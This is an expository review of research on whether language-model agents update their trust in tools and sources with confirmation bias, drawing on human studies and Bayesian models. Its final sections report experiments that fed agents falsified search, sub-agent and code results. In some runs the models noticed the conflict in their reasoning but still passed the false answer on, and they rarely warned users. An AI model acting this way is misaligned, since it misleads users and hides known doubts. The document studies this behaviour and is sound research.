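# Whether language models update their trust in tools and sources with confirmation bias

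## What trust updating is and what would count as confirmation bias

Trust updating is the change in how much someone relies on a source of information after learning something about its reliability. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, with sources including nuclear plant managers, stock forecasters and, more recently, AI advisers. It is now relevant to large language models because many of them work as agents, taking a series of steps towards a goal and using outside tools along the way. These agents depend on search results, retrieved documents, program output and other models' answers, all of which are sometimes wrong. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already thinks. In trust updating, it would mean losing too little trust in a trusted source when it fails and gaining too little trust in a distrusted source when it is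 right.

Suppose an agent is collecting the founding dates of companies and calls the same search tool ten times. The user then points out that two of the ten dates were wrong. The agent asks the tool for an eleventh date and gets one. The agent can copy the date down, look for a second source first, or drop the tool and use another.

Counting alone gives the tool a reliability (how often it is right on questions of this kind) of 80%, if the other eight dates were correct, which nobody has confirmed. But what the agent does could also depend on whether it relied heavily on search tools from the start, whether it picked this tool over a rival, and whether the eleventh date matches the one the model would have given from its own training. The agent's trust in the tool is how far it relies on the tool. Which of the three courses the agent takes is stronger evidence of that trust than what the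 model writes about the tool when asked.

### How trust can change when the weights do not

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input text into output text, normally stay the same while it is in use. By the eleventh search, the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces each new piece of output, has grown to include ten queries, ten results and the user's correction. Any shift in trust must come from that text, or from notes that the agent's software saved earlier and has now added to the context.

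If nobody tells the agent about the two false dates, it has no outcome feedback, meaning information about whether the source's earlier answers were right, and it can judge the source only by whether the dates looked plausible. If the session ends and the software keeps no notes, the next session starts with the level of trust the model learned in training. A note such as "Search tool unreliable for company dates" keeps the verdict but loses the count of eight and two, so the agent can't add later successes to that count. Developers can train a new model on such experiences, but that changes the new model's initial trust without updating the old model.

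Psychological terms also need care. A learning rate fitted to a model's choices describes how those choices shift with the text, but it does not imply that the model stores a trust score. Experiments can therefore study trust by changing only the text. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote the past records of two conflicting sources into the prompt, then swapped the records and left the rest of the scenario unchanged. They asked each question in a separate context, so the model could not draw on its earlier answers and any effect of the swap came through the text.

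### Trust in a source and belief in a claim

Suppose a search tool returns a page saying the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899. A model that answers 1889 without the tool will probably reject the claim, but may keep using the tool to look up company dates. Its belief about the tower has not changed, and its trust in the tool may not have changed either. If the tool instead returns 1889 and the model repeats it, we learn nothing about the model's trust, because it would have given the same answer without the tool.

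A model's belief in a claim depends on its trust in the source, its own answer, and any other evidence in the context, so one accepted or rejected claim cannot measure trust. A researcher has to keep the claim the same and vary the source's record, or observe how the agent treats the source's next answer to a question for which the model has no answer of its own. Even a change of answer is hard to interpret, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A model that seems to ignore a source's bad record may have missed it, noticed it but given it no weight, or used it but given more weight to something else, such as the order of the reports. Choice between tools is also an imperfect measure of trust, because an agent may use a tool it trusts less if that tool is cheaper or faster.

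### Four ways for updating to be lopsided

A simple account of learning from outcomes treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 and moves it after each outcome:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the source was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the outcome and what one expected, and the learning rate is the share of that gap by which trust moves. If trust starts at 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, a failure lowers trust to 0.72, while a success raises it to 0.82. The failure moves trust four times as far, even though the learning rate is the same, because it is the bigger surprise. A steep fall after a failure therefore doesn't show that the updating is uneven. The test is whether equal surprises get unequal weight, or whether something other than the outcome is changing trust.

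An agent has an outcome asymmetry if it learns more from failures than from successes, or the reverse, regardless of its prior trust (its trust before the latest outcome). For example, it might sharply reduce its use of any tool that returns a false date but only slowly increase its use of accurate tools.

An agent with a prior-trust asymmetry learns more from outcomes that fit its existing trust. For example, it hardly reduces its use of a well-trusted search engine after a false result, but abandons one it trusted little after the same mistake.

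An agent has a choice asymmetry if it learns more from outcomes that show its own choice was right. For example, an agent that chose a search engine over a database raises its trust in the engine more after a correct date than it would have if the user had chosen the engine.

An agreement asymmetry means trusting a source more because it agrees with what one already believes. For example, a model shows this asymmetry if it comes to rely on a tool because the tool's dates match its own answers, whether or not anyone has checked the dates.

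These asymmetries can have opposing effects. When a trusted tool fails, an agent that learns mostly from failures will lower its trust a lot, while an agent with a prior-trust asymmetry will lower it only a little. If an agent picks a distrusted tool because nothing better is available, and the tool succeeds, a choice asymmetry leads to a large gain in trust and a prior-trust asymmetry to a small one. An agent could have two strong asymmetries that cancel out in a given test, and so appear to learn even-handedly.

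The prior-trust asymmetry is confirmation bias about a source in the strict sense. The choice and agreement asymmetries are closely related, since each favours evidence that supports a decision or belief the agent already has. Learning more from failures is a different asymmetry, and for a trusted source it works in the opposite direction. An asymmetry counts as a bias only if it departs from a Bayesian benchmark, the update that probability theory prescribes under stated assumptions about the source. For example, if the user who reported the two false dates is often mistaken, discounting the report is sensible.

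### What people do

The best-known claim about human trust is that it is easier to lose than to gain. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, based this "asymmetry principle" on attitudes to nuclear energy, where negative events affected reported trust much more than positive ones did. This looks like an outcome asymmetry, but it could also be a prior-trust asymmetry if respondents already distrusted the industry, because the negative events would then have confirmed what they believed.

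Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tried to separate these explanations with a questionnaire on genetically modified food. It was completed by 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against the technology. Negative events again had the greater effect overall, but most of this pattern is explained by people with clearly positive or negative attitudes interpreting events in line with those attitudes. Among people in the middle, negative events still had more effect. Both asymmetries therefore seem to be real, and which one appears depends on how settled a person's view already is. Two earlier surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, also found evidence that both the kind of news and initial general trust matter.

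The asymmetry principle, which predicts that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, has clearly failed at least once at the national level. According to the surveys analysed in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, British trust in those managers fell between 1996 and 1999, after a series of negative media events, and then rose sharply by 2002.

Surveys of this kind record what people say about their trust. Measuring how trust changes from one outcome to the next requires having people watch a source succeed and fail many times. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), 26 people watched three financial advisers forecast whether a stock would rise or fall. One adviser was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%. Before seeing each forecast, participants bet for or against the adviser, and then they learned whether the forecast was right. They did this 36 times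 per adviser. They bet for the best adviser on 84% of trials and for the worst on 23%, so they were learning, but they still bet for the adviser who was no better than chance on 67% of trials.

Leong and Zaki compared two mathematical models of those bets. One updates by Bayes' rule. The other gives less weight to any outcome that goes against expectation, by mixing in some of the likelihood of the expected outcome. The share mixed in is the distance between the adviser's expected accuracy and 50%. Suppose a participant expects an adviser to be right 70% of the time, which makes the share 0.2, and the adviser makes a mistake. Under Bayes' rule, a mistake is three times as likely from a 25% adviser as from a 75% adviser (0.75 against 0.25). Mixing changes these likelihoods to 0.65 and 0.35, which lowers the ratio to a little under two to one. If the participant expected the adviser to be right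 every time, the share would be 0.5, the two likelihoods would be equal, and the participant would learn nothing from the mistake.

The second account, combined with optimistic initial expectations, closely matched participants' decisions. The optimism disappeared when Leong and Zaki gave other participants well-calibrated expectations. This is the most direct human evidence for a prior-trust asymmetry, but some of what looks like loyalty to a trusted adviser could be a choice asymmetry. People who expect an adviser to be right will mostly bet on the adviser, so an outcome that confirms their expectation usually also means they bet correctly.

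Leong and Zaki adapted their task from *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013), whose main behavioural finding concerns agreement between participants and forecasters. In that earlier study, 25 participants lay in a brain scanner and bet on forecasters of an asset's price, four presented as people and four as algorithms. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, whatever the asset did, so the participants' own opinion of where the price was heading should have made no difference to how they rated a forecaster.

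Participants updated their trust in people and algorithms differently. After a correct forecast by a person, participants were more willing to bet on that person again if they had probably agreed with the forecast, and they gave hardly any credit for correct forecasts they had disagreed with. For algorithms, agreement had little effect on the credit for being right. After wrong forecasts, agreement softened the penalty for both, but the effect was larger for algorithms, which were penalized most when the participant had disagreed with the failed forecast. The people and algorithms differed only in their description and in whether the screen showed a face or an abstract pattern. We don't know whether a language model would treat a search tool more like the person or the algorithm.

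The study is small, and Boorman and colleagues inferred agreement from a model of each participant's beliefs about the price instead of asking participants directly. They also suggest, charitably, that participants may have assumed the forecasters were following the asset much as they themselves were, in which case a forecast that looked sensible would be some evidence of skill.

In both betting experiments, people learned after every forecast whether it had been right. Agents often get no such feedback. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018; journal version 2021) examines how people judge advisers without it. The paper starts from the idea that agreement can be legitimate evidence of an adviser's accuracy. If a participant is right with probability *a* on a two-way question, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors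 are independent, the two agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A participant who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree 62% of the time with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and 54% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. Over many questions, this small gap distinguishes the better adviser from the worse. People can distinguish them better still if they give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer.

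Agreement is a misleading clue to an adviser's accuracy when the adviser and participant make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung created this situation in their second experiment, in which 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. The four advisers were about 80% or 60% accurate and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time, in every combination. The adviser with low accuracy and high agreement was slightly more likely to agree when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right.

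Half of the participants got no feedback on individual answers. Agreement raised their ratings of trust in the advisers, while accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did affect how far advice moved their answers, but agreement affected it more. The other half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Accuracy mattered most for them, but agreement still raised trust in advisers who were equally accurate, and Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as a possible explanation. This effect of agreement is better evidence of bias than the larger one in the group without feedback, because that group had few other clues to how accurate the advisers were.

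A third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, the adviser who tended to agree with participants' confident answers got the highest trust ratings on average, though not reliably higher than both of the others. With feedback, the same adviser got the lowest ratings.

In the most recent of these experiments, the adviser was an AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 50 answers from an AI about which colour of moving dots was more numerous, each with a confidence score. Participants judged whether each answer was right and then found out. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could not form a useful opinion of their own, and agreement with the AI was not a factor. The AI was right half the time in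 all four conditions, but its confidence scores differed. It overstated its confidence to some participants and understated it to others. A third group saw standard scores, and for a fourth, high confidence signalled a wrong answer.

Li and Steyvers fitted a version of the learning rule above, with trust on a log-odds scale. Baseline trust, the tendency to think the AI right regardless of its stated confidence, had one learning rate after the AI's errors and another after its correct answers. For the overconfident AI, the rates were 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers, which, taken alone, looks like Slovic's principle. The pattern reversed for the underconfident AI, with rates of 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The rates were more even in the other two conditions.

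At first, people treated an answer with 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right. By the last trial, based on the fitted values, they treated it as roughly 13% likely to be right from the overconfident AI and 92% from the underconfident one. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to whichever feedback is most informative about the AI they are using, which is closer to good sense than to bias. However, the rates come from a model with six fitted parameters per person, and the figures for baseline trust cover only part of what people learned. With the overconfident AI, people's sensitivity to the confidence score also changed, and it moved far more after correct answers than after errors (0.55 against 0.05).

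When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to adapt, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who failed to adapt updated their baseline trust in the source about as fast as those who adapted, but they didn't revise their assumption that a confident answer is a better one.

None of these experiments isolates a choice asymmetry. The human evidence for that comes mostly from slot-machine tasks, where people learn about options instead of sources. Even setting that asymmetry aside, saying that a language model updates its trust "like humans" means very little without specifying which humans and which task. An agent that abandons a trusted search tool after one false date resembles the people in Slovic's research. If it keeps using the tool, it resembles Leong and Zaki's participants, and if it keeps using the tool because the false date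 matched its own answer, it resembles Boorman's. Li and Steyvers' participants kept or lost trust depending on which AI they were using.

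## How much trust should move after a success or a failure

Whether the people in those experiments were biased depends on how far their trust should have moved. Probability theory can answer that, but only if we specify what an agent knew about the source beforehand and how accurate the feedback is. The simplest case has a source whose reliability never changes and feedback that is always correct.

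### Counting successes and failures

In the easy case, an agent only has to count successes and failures. Suppose it has 8 successes and 2 failures of a search tool in mind. The tool's true reliability could be 0.8, but it could also be 0.7 or 0.9, and the Beta distribution gives the plausibility of each value. With *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausibility of a reliability *r* is proportional to *r*^(*s* − 1) × (1 − *r*)^(*f* − 1). The agent's trust is the average of this distribution, *s* / (*s* + *f*), which is 0.80 here and is also the chance that the tool's next answer will be right.

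A source with reliability *r* is right with probability *r*, so a success multiplies the formula by *r*, which adds one to *s*. A failure multiplies it by 1 − *r*, which adds one to *f*. A success therefore raises trust to 9/11, or 0.818, and a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.727. The fall is four times the rise, as it was with a fixed learning rate, and the rate is again the same for both outcomes, 1/11.

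For a distrusted source that starts with 2 successes and 8 failures, a success instead moves trust more than a failure does. A success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.273, and a failure lowers it to 0.182.

The counts include the trust the agent started with. An agent with no opinion starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes every reliability equally plausible. After seeing seven successes and one failure, it has counts of 8 and 2. Another agent might start with 80 and 20 before seeing any outcomes. Both have a trust of 0.80, but the first should change its trust much more after the next outcome.

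| Successes and failures in mind | Trust | After a success | After a failure | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 1/6 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.727 | 1/11 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 1/101 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.20 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 1/11 |

The learning rate shrinks as the record grows, because each new outcome is a smaller part of the whole. That is right for a stable source. If a source can change, say because a website stops updating its pages, old outcomes should count for less over time, and a constant learning rate makes more sense. Clustered failures then matter more than the same number spread out, whereas in the counting model their order makes no difference.

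### When the feedback may be wrong

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this kind of learning outcome-based and note that it assumes the final outcome is certain. Agents can rarely be certain of the outcome. A user who corrects a date may be misremembering it, and a test program can have bugs.

Suppose a checker that is right 90% of the time reports that a search tool got a date wrong. If the tool is 95% reliable, it gets 50 out of 1,000 dates wrong, and the checker flags 45 of them. The checker also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct dates. Since 45 of the 140 flags are real errors, this flag has a 32% chance of being right. For a tool that is 30% reliable, the same calculation gives 630 real errors among 660 flags, or 95%. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*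 gives an everyday example. If a friend who lives near hills with coyotes says she saw a coyote, you believe her, but if she says she saw a polar bear, you assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

Some explaining away is therefore rational, and it can look just like bias. Suppose an agent's trust in a tool is based on 19 successes and 1 failure. A certain failure would cut that trust from 0.95 to 0.905. A failure reported by the checker should cut it only to 0.937, because there is still a 68% chance that the tool was right. A reported success should raise it to 0.952. A researcher who treated the checker's reports as certain would calculate a learning rate of 0.042 after reported successes and 0.014 after reported errors. For a distrusted source with 6 successes and 14 failures, the rates would be 0.034 and 0.040, respectively. These rates match the pattern of a prior-trust asymmetry,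 even though the agent follows Bayes' rule.

An agent can reasonably discount a reported error by doubting the checker, but if the checker is better than chance, the report should still lower trust in the source at least slightly. Discounting alone therefore can't explain why an agent's trust would rise after such a report.

The agent may not know how good the checker is either. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a Bayesian who puts some weight on the stated account of how a signal arises and the rest on an alternative. Each signal then changes both what the agent believes about the world and how much weight it gives the stated account. Suppose that, according to its documentation, a monitoring program raises an alarm for 80% of a tool's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The agent gives the documentation a weight of 0.8 and the remaining 0.2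 to the possibility that the alarm goes off half the time whether the answer is right or wrong. If the documentation is accurate, an alarm is four times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. With the agent's doubt included, it is 2.8 times as likely.

If the documented figures are instead 8% and 2%, their ratio is still four to one, but an alarm is rare if the documentation is right and common if the program is broken. The ratio drops to 1.4 once the agent allows for a broken program. If right and wrong answers were equally likely beforehand, the agent's confidence in the documentation falls from 80% to 29% after an alarm. A rational agent may therefore give a rare alarm little weight and distrust the program that raised it. Noor and Yang show that this model produces a form of confirmation bias even when the agent follows Bayes' rule.

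People don't discount unreliable feedback by the right amount. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people choose between slot machines and learn the results from computerized informants that they knew were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Participants learned more from the more accurate informants, as they should, but they also learned from the one that was right half the time, whose reports contain no information. They hadn't been told explicitly that this amounts to random feedback. Relative to how much they learned overall, they also favoured good news over bad more strongly when the informant was less credible. The experiment measures choice between options, not trust in the informants, but it shows that a Bayesian benchmark can distinguish doubt justified by a source's unreliability from doubt that is merely convenient.

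### When nobody says who was right

An agent that gets no feedback on whether a source was right can still judge the source by whether it agrees with the agent's own beliefs, as participants did in Pescetelli and Yeung's study.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a certain company is still independent. It consults a source that is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin flip. An accurate source agrees with the agent 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a coin flip agrees 50% of the time. If the source agrees, the chance that it is accurate rises from 50% to 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 26%. The agent's confidence that the company is independent should also change, to 95% after agreement and 79% after disagreement.

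But suppose the agent is wrong because a rival bought the company after the model's training ended. An accurate source will usually report the takeover, and the agent will trust it less even though the report is correct. If this happens with three different companies, the agent's estimate of the chance that the source is accurate falls to 4%. For a source with the same outdated information, which repeats all three mistakes, the estimate rises to 82%. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent's 90% confidence in its own knowledge is not justified. If it were, the agent would make three such errors in a row only once in a thousand times, whereas outdated knowledge produces many errors together.

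The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong when the same claim comes up repeatedly. Suppose the source investigates one company five separate times, with independent errors, and contradicts the agent every time. A full calculation tracks all four combinations of the claim being true or false and the source being accurate or not. It puts the claim at 31% and the chance that the source is accurate at 65%, because a source that was guessing at random would rarely give the same answer five times in a row. A widely used model by the philosopher Erik Olsson simplifies this by updating the belief using the current trust and the trust using the current belief, then carrying the two results forward separately. In this example, it puts the claim at 59% and the source at 7%, because it doesn't keep track of the fact that if the claim is false, the source was right every time.

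Von Sydow and colleagues describe simulations of Olsson's model as "disastrous". Isolated agents that updated their trust did about as well as agents that kept it fixed, and slightly worse when the source's accuracy was well above chance. Updating helped somewhat when the agents started with accurate knowledge of how often the claim is true. The shortcut can also push an agent's trust in a source below 50%. On a yes-or-no question, the agent then treats whatever the source reports as evidence for the opposite, so it grows surer of its own view each time the source contradicts it. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues more generally that beliefs and judgements of sources can reinforce each other, and that repeated Bayesian updating on testimony can end with the agent finding credible only those evaluations of sources that support the testimony it already accepts.

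Even a small slant in an agent's own judgement can greatly distort how much it trusts its sources. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models a person who follows the news on many issues and never learns the truth about any of them. The person compares each source's reports with their own reasoning, which they assume is noisy but unbiased. The model defines accuracy as correlation with the truth, and bias as correlation with a political slant that is unrelated to the truth.

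The person's reasoning can match a source's reports because both track the truth, which contributes own accuracy × source accuracy to the correlation between them. It can also match because both lean the same way, which contributes own bias × source bias. Someone who assumes they have no bias puts the whole match down to truth and divides by their own accuracy. The result is

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

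A small bias distorts people's trust in sources more when they are less able to work things out for themselves. If a person has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of only 0.1, they place a trust of 0.6 in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6, which is correct. But they place a trust of 0.67 in a like-minded source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, so they prefer it to the more accurate one. If that source leaned the other way, they would trust it at 0.33. Halving the person's own accuracy to 0.15 raises their trust in the like-minded source to 0.83.

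People who assume they are unbiased but are unsure of their own accuracy may end up overrating it, because under that assumption nothing else can explain what they see. Seeing a wide range of sources may help, make no difference or make things worse. When a language model checks another model's answers against its own, the worrying case is a second model trained on much the same text, since the two are likely to share mistakes.

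### Misreading the outcome

So far the agent has registered every report correctly, though it has sometimes reasoned from a false assumption. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models something closer to what most people mean by confirmation bias. An agent has to decide between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with probability *θ*. When a signal goes against the hypothesis the agent currently favours, the agent misreads it as support with probability *q*. The agent doesn't know it does this, and applies Bayes' rule to the signals it thinks it saw.

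Rabin and Schrag's examples are about teachers and pupils, but their model fits trust in a source just as well. Suppose an agent is judging whether a search tool is right 75% of the time or only 25%. The true figure is 75%, but the agent has come to believe it is 25%. The tool fails 25% of the time, and with *q* at 0.5 the agent also mistakes half of the successes for failures, which adds 37.5%. It therefore counts 62.5% of the results as failures, so on average more experience makes it more certain of its mistaken belief.

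This trap exists whenever *q* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*θ*), which is one third in this example. With *q* at 0.5, an agent that starts out neutral has a 13% chance of becoming certain of the wrong hypothesis, however much evidence it gets. If the tools are harder to tell apart, at 60% and 40%, the chance rises to 34%. Below the threshold, the agent always settles on the correct hypothesis eventually.

It is reasonable to interpret an unclear outcome using what one already knows. If a search tool returns the year a company was founded but the user had its incorporation date in mind, the user's complaint is ambiguous, and the tool's record is a fair guide to what went wrong. Rabin and Schrag make the same point about a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably let earlier impressions of the pupil influence the mark, but it is a mistake to then treat the mark as fresh evidence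 about the pupil.

The checker from earlier illustrates the difference. After a reported error, an agent whose trust rests on 19 successes and 1 failure should lower that trust from 0.95 to 0.937. If it decides that the tool was probably right and records a success, its trust rises to 0.952. The agent has then used its prior trust twice, first to interpret the report and again by counting that interpretation as new evidence. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this "double updating" and show that it can make people's beliefs diverge even when they have seen identical evidence. Saved notes can lead an agent into the same error, because a note that reads "tool correct" leaves out that somebody complained and the agent explained the complaint away.

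Interpreting ambiguous evidence through one's existing beliefs can still be useful. Fryer and colleagues find it close to optimal for someone who has to settle on a reading of each ambiguous signal and cares much more about the near future than the distant one. Bhui (2022) suggests that it can speed up learning by filling in missing information with a best guess, as statisticians do with missing data. In Bhui's experiment, people saw only part of each outcome, and a Bayesian model built on this idea explained their behaviour and stated beliefs better than more traditional learning models did.

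### When lopsided learning earns more

All of this assumes that the aim is accurate trust, which is not always best for an agent that cares only about picking the better of two tools. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents that chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw what both would have paid. The agents with confirmation bias learned more when the chosen machine paid out or the rejected one didn't, and less from outcomes that favored the rejected machine.

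When the agents always picked the machine they rated higher, those that used plain averaging earned about 0.2% more. When their choices were partly random, the confirmatory agents earned 1.6% to 5.5% more, depending on the amount of randomness. They did better because biased learning exaggerates the gap between the options, which makes a random error less likely to lead an agent to the worse machine. In one simulation, agents came to estimate that a machine paying out 65% of the time did so about 80% of the time, and they underrated the one that paid out 35% of the time.

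Too much bias leads to the trap that Rabin and Schrag describe, in which the agent settles on the worse option and keeps confirming its choice. For agents whose choices are not random, Lefebvre and colleagues derive the ratio of confirming to disconfirming learning rates above which this becomes possible. If the better option succeeds with probability *p*₊ and the worse one with probability *p*₋, the critical ratio is the square root of (1/*p*₋ − 1) / (1/*p*₊ − 1). For tools that are right 75% and 25% of the time, the ratio is 3. For tools that are right 80% and 70% of the time, it is only 1.3, so even a slight bias can leave the agent stuck with the worse of two decent tools.

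The argument is weaker still for most agents that use tools, because they see only the result of the tool they called. In the simulations of that situation, learning more from successes worked better when both options usually failed, and learning more from failures worked better when both usually succeeded. Tools worth calling usually succeed, so they fall under the second case. If an agent overrates two good tools, both ratings approach 100% and the gap between them shrinks. Agents also use trust to decide whether to check an answer, so they need the right level of trust as well as the right ranking. An agent that gives an 80% rating to a tool that succeeds 65% of the time will pick it correctly but check its answers too rarely.

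### What an experiment has to control

To show that a language model is biased, an experiment has to rule out other explanations for how it updates its trust. If the model chooses its own sources, it will gather longer records for those it trusts, and a counting agent should have a lower learning rate for a source with a longer record. The model's continued trust in a source after a failure would then reflect how much it has seen. If the successes come early and the failures late, even a counting agent will seem to learn more from successes, because its learning rate was higher at the start. The researcher should therefore assign the sources, give each one the same number of outcomes, and mix successes and failures evenly.

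The outcomes have to be clear, so the experiment should either give the model no reason to doubt the feedback or tell it how often the feedback is wrong. The researcher can then calculate how much discounting is justified. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' slot-machine informants are a good template. It also helps to use questions that the model can't answer by itself. Otherwise it can compare every outcome with its own answer, and the researcher could mistake an asymmetry caused by agreement with that answer for a different effect.

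To work out how much trust should move, a researcher needs to know both how reliable the agent expects the source to be and how much evidence that expectation rests on. An agent whose trust is based on 4 successes and 1 failure expects the source to be right 80% of the time, as does an agent whose trust is based on 80 successes and 20 failures. After one more failure, the first agent's estimate should fall by 13 percentage points and the second's by less than one. A researcher can set the prior by including a record of a chosen length in the prompt, and should then check that the model's reliance on the source matches that record before showing it any new outcomes.

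Finally, a model may keep using a source simply because it tends to repeat its choices. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran re-examined ten published slot-machine experiments with people. They simulated learners who gave equal weight to good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat earlier choices, then analysed the simulated choices with the usual method, which is supposed to separate habit from bias. They found a confirmation bias in nearly all of the experiments, although the simulated learners had none. With a stricter test that allows for this error, some of the published biases disappeared, but a bias remained across the studies combined. The same check would suit language models. Researchers could simulate an agent that weighs good and bad outcomes equally but tends to repeat itself, run the planned analysis on its choices, and count as bias only what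 exceeds the bias measured in that agent.

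## How much models trust tools and sources before seeing any record

Before a language model has seen a search tool succeed or fail, it already trusts the tool to some degree, based on its training and the prompt's description of the tool. This prior trust limits how far trust can move later. At a trust of 0.97, a failure moves trust about 32 times as far as a success does, even with the same learning rate for both. Someone counting how often the model relies on the tool would see a large drop after a failure and hardly any gain after a success, and could mistake this for an outcome asymmetry. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) raises the same problem for beliefs, since supporting evidence can't raise a model's confidence in a claim it already puts at 100%.

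Researchers usually measure prior trust by making a source return false content and checking whether that content reaches the model's final answer. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which it does. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the source.

### False results from search, sub-agents and code

Yang, Song and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026). They tested 14 models with three tools each. The models included smaller commercial ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, and open-weight ones such as Qwen3-235B.

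Agents used the web search tool to answer 418 factual questions. They wrote their own queries to a real search service, and another model rewrote the results to support a fixed false answer. In the main condition, the false answer was plausible, usually because it had once been true (for example, that Olaf Scholz is Germany's chancellor).

The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that takes on part of a job. Agents had to summarise papers and novels. The sub-agent gave them a five-sentence summary of each, but not the text. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. In the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, the network used convolution instead of attention.

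The third tool ran the agent's own programs on 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

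Deferring to a tool can be the right policy even when it sometimes replaces a correct answer, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily show blind trust. If an agent and a tool disagree and their errors are independent, the agent should side with whichever is more often right on questions of that kind. Six of the models answered 94.2% of the search questions correctly when the results were genuine, while the 14 models averaged 54.7% without search. A model that can't tell which of its own answers are right will usually answer more accurately by deferring.

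Models should defer less on facts that never change, and they did adopt false answers less often there (59.7%, against 76.6% for fast-changing facts). But on questions they had answered correctly by themselves, they switched to the false answer almost equally often for both kinds of fact (53.9% and 56.1%). All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

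Agents also accepted some absurd answers. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and impossible numbers 36.9% of the time. In the arithmetic task, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong results that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, so they were checking plausibility to some extent.

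Larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. Each model received each question only once, so the individual figures are imprecise.

Other experiments found different levels of trust in different tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items using the links between them. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. *ToolGate* (2026) found much less trust among agents that answer questions about images. When an agent was right at first and a tool then gave it a wrong output, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases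 (43 of 309). A model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judging disagreed on at least one point for 35% of the tool calls.

Whether a model adopts false information can depend on how it is presented. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a heading for retrieved context. Models adopted false search content at similar rates in all three cases, between 75% and 83%. For arithmetic, they adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers presented as code output, 1.8% of those from the user and 3.8% of those in the context. Models may do the sum themselves when the number comes from the user or the context, so trust in code is only one possible reason for the gap.

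In some tasks, trust starts so high that it can hardly rise. When agents had to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents and could only ask a sub-agent for a report, they adopted 94.7% of the false answers it reported. An experiment starting from that level could easily detect a loss of trust but not a gain.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Models often noted that something was wrong and passed the result on anyway. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models reported the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Some of these conflicts were about rounding or formatting rather than the number itself. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false search or code results included a warning to the user.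 Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of such search runs, the figure was 1.5%.

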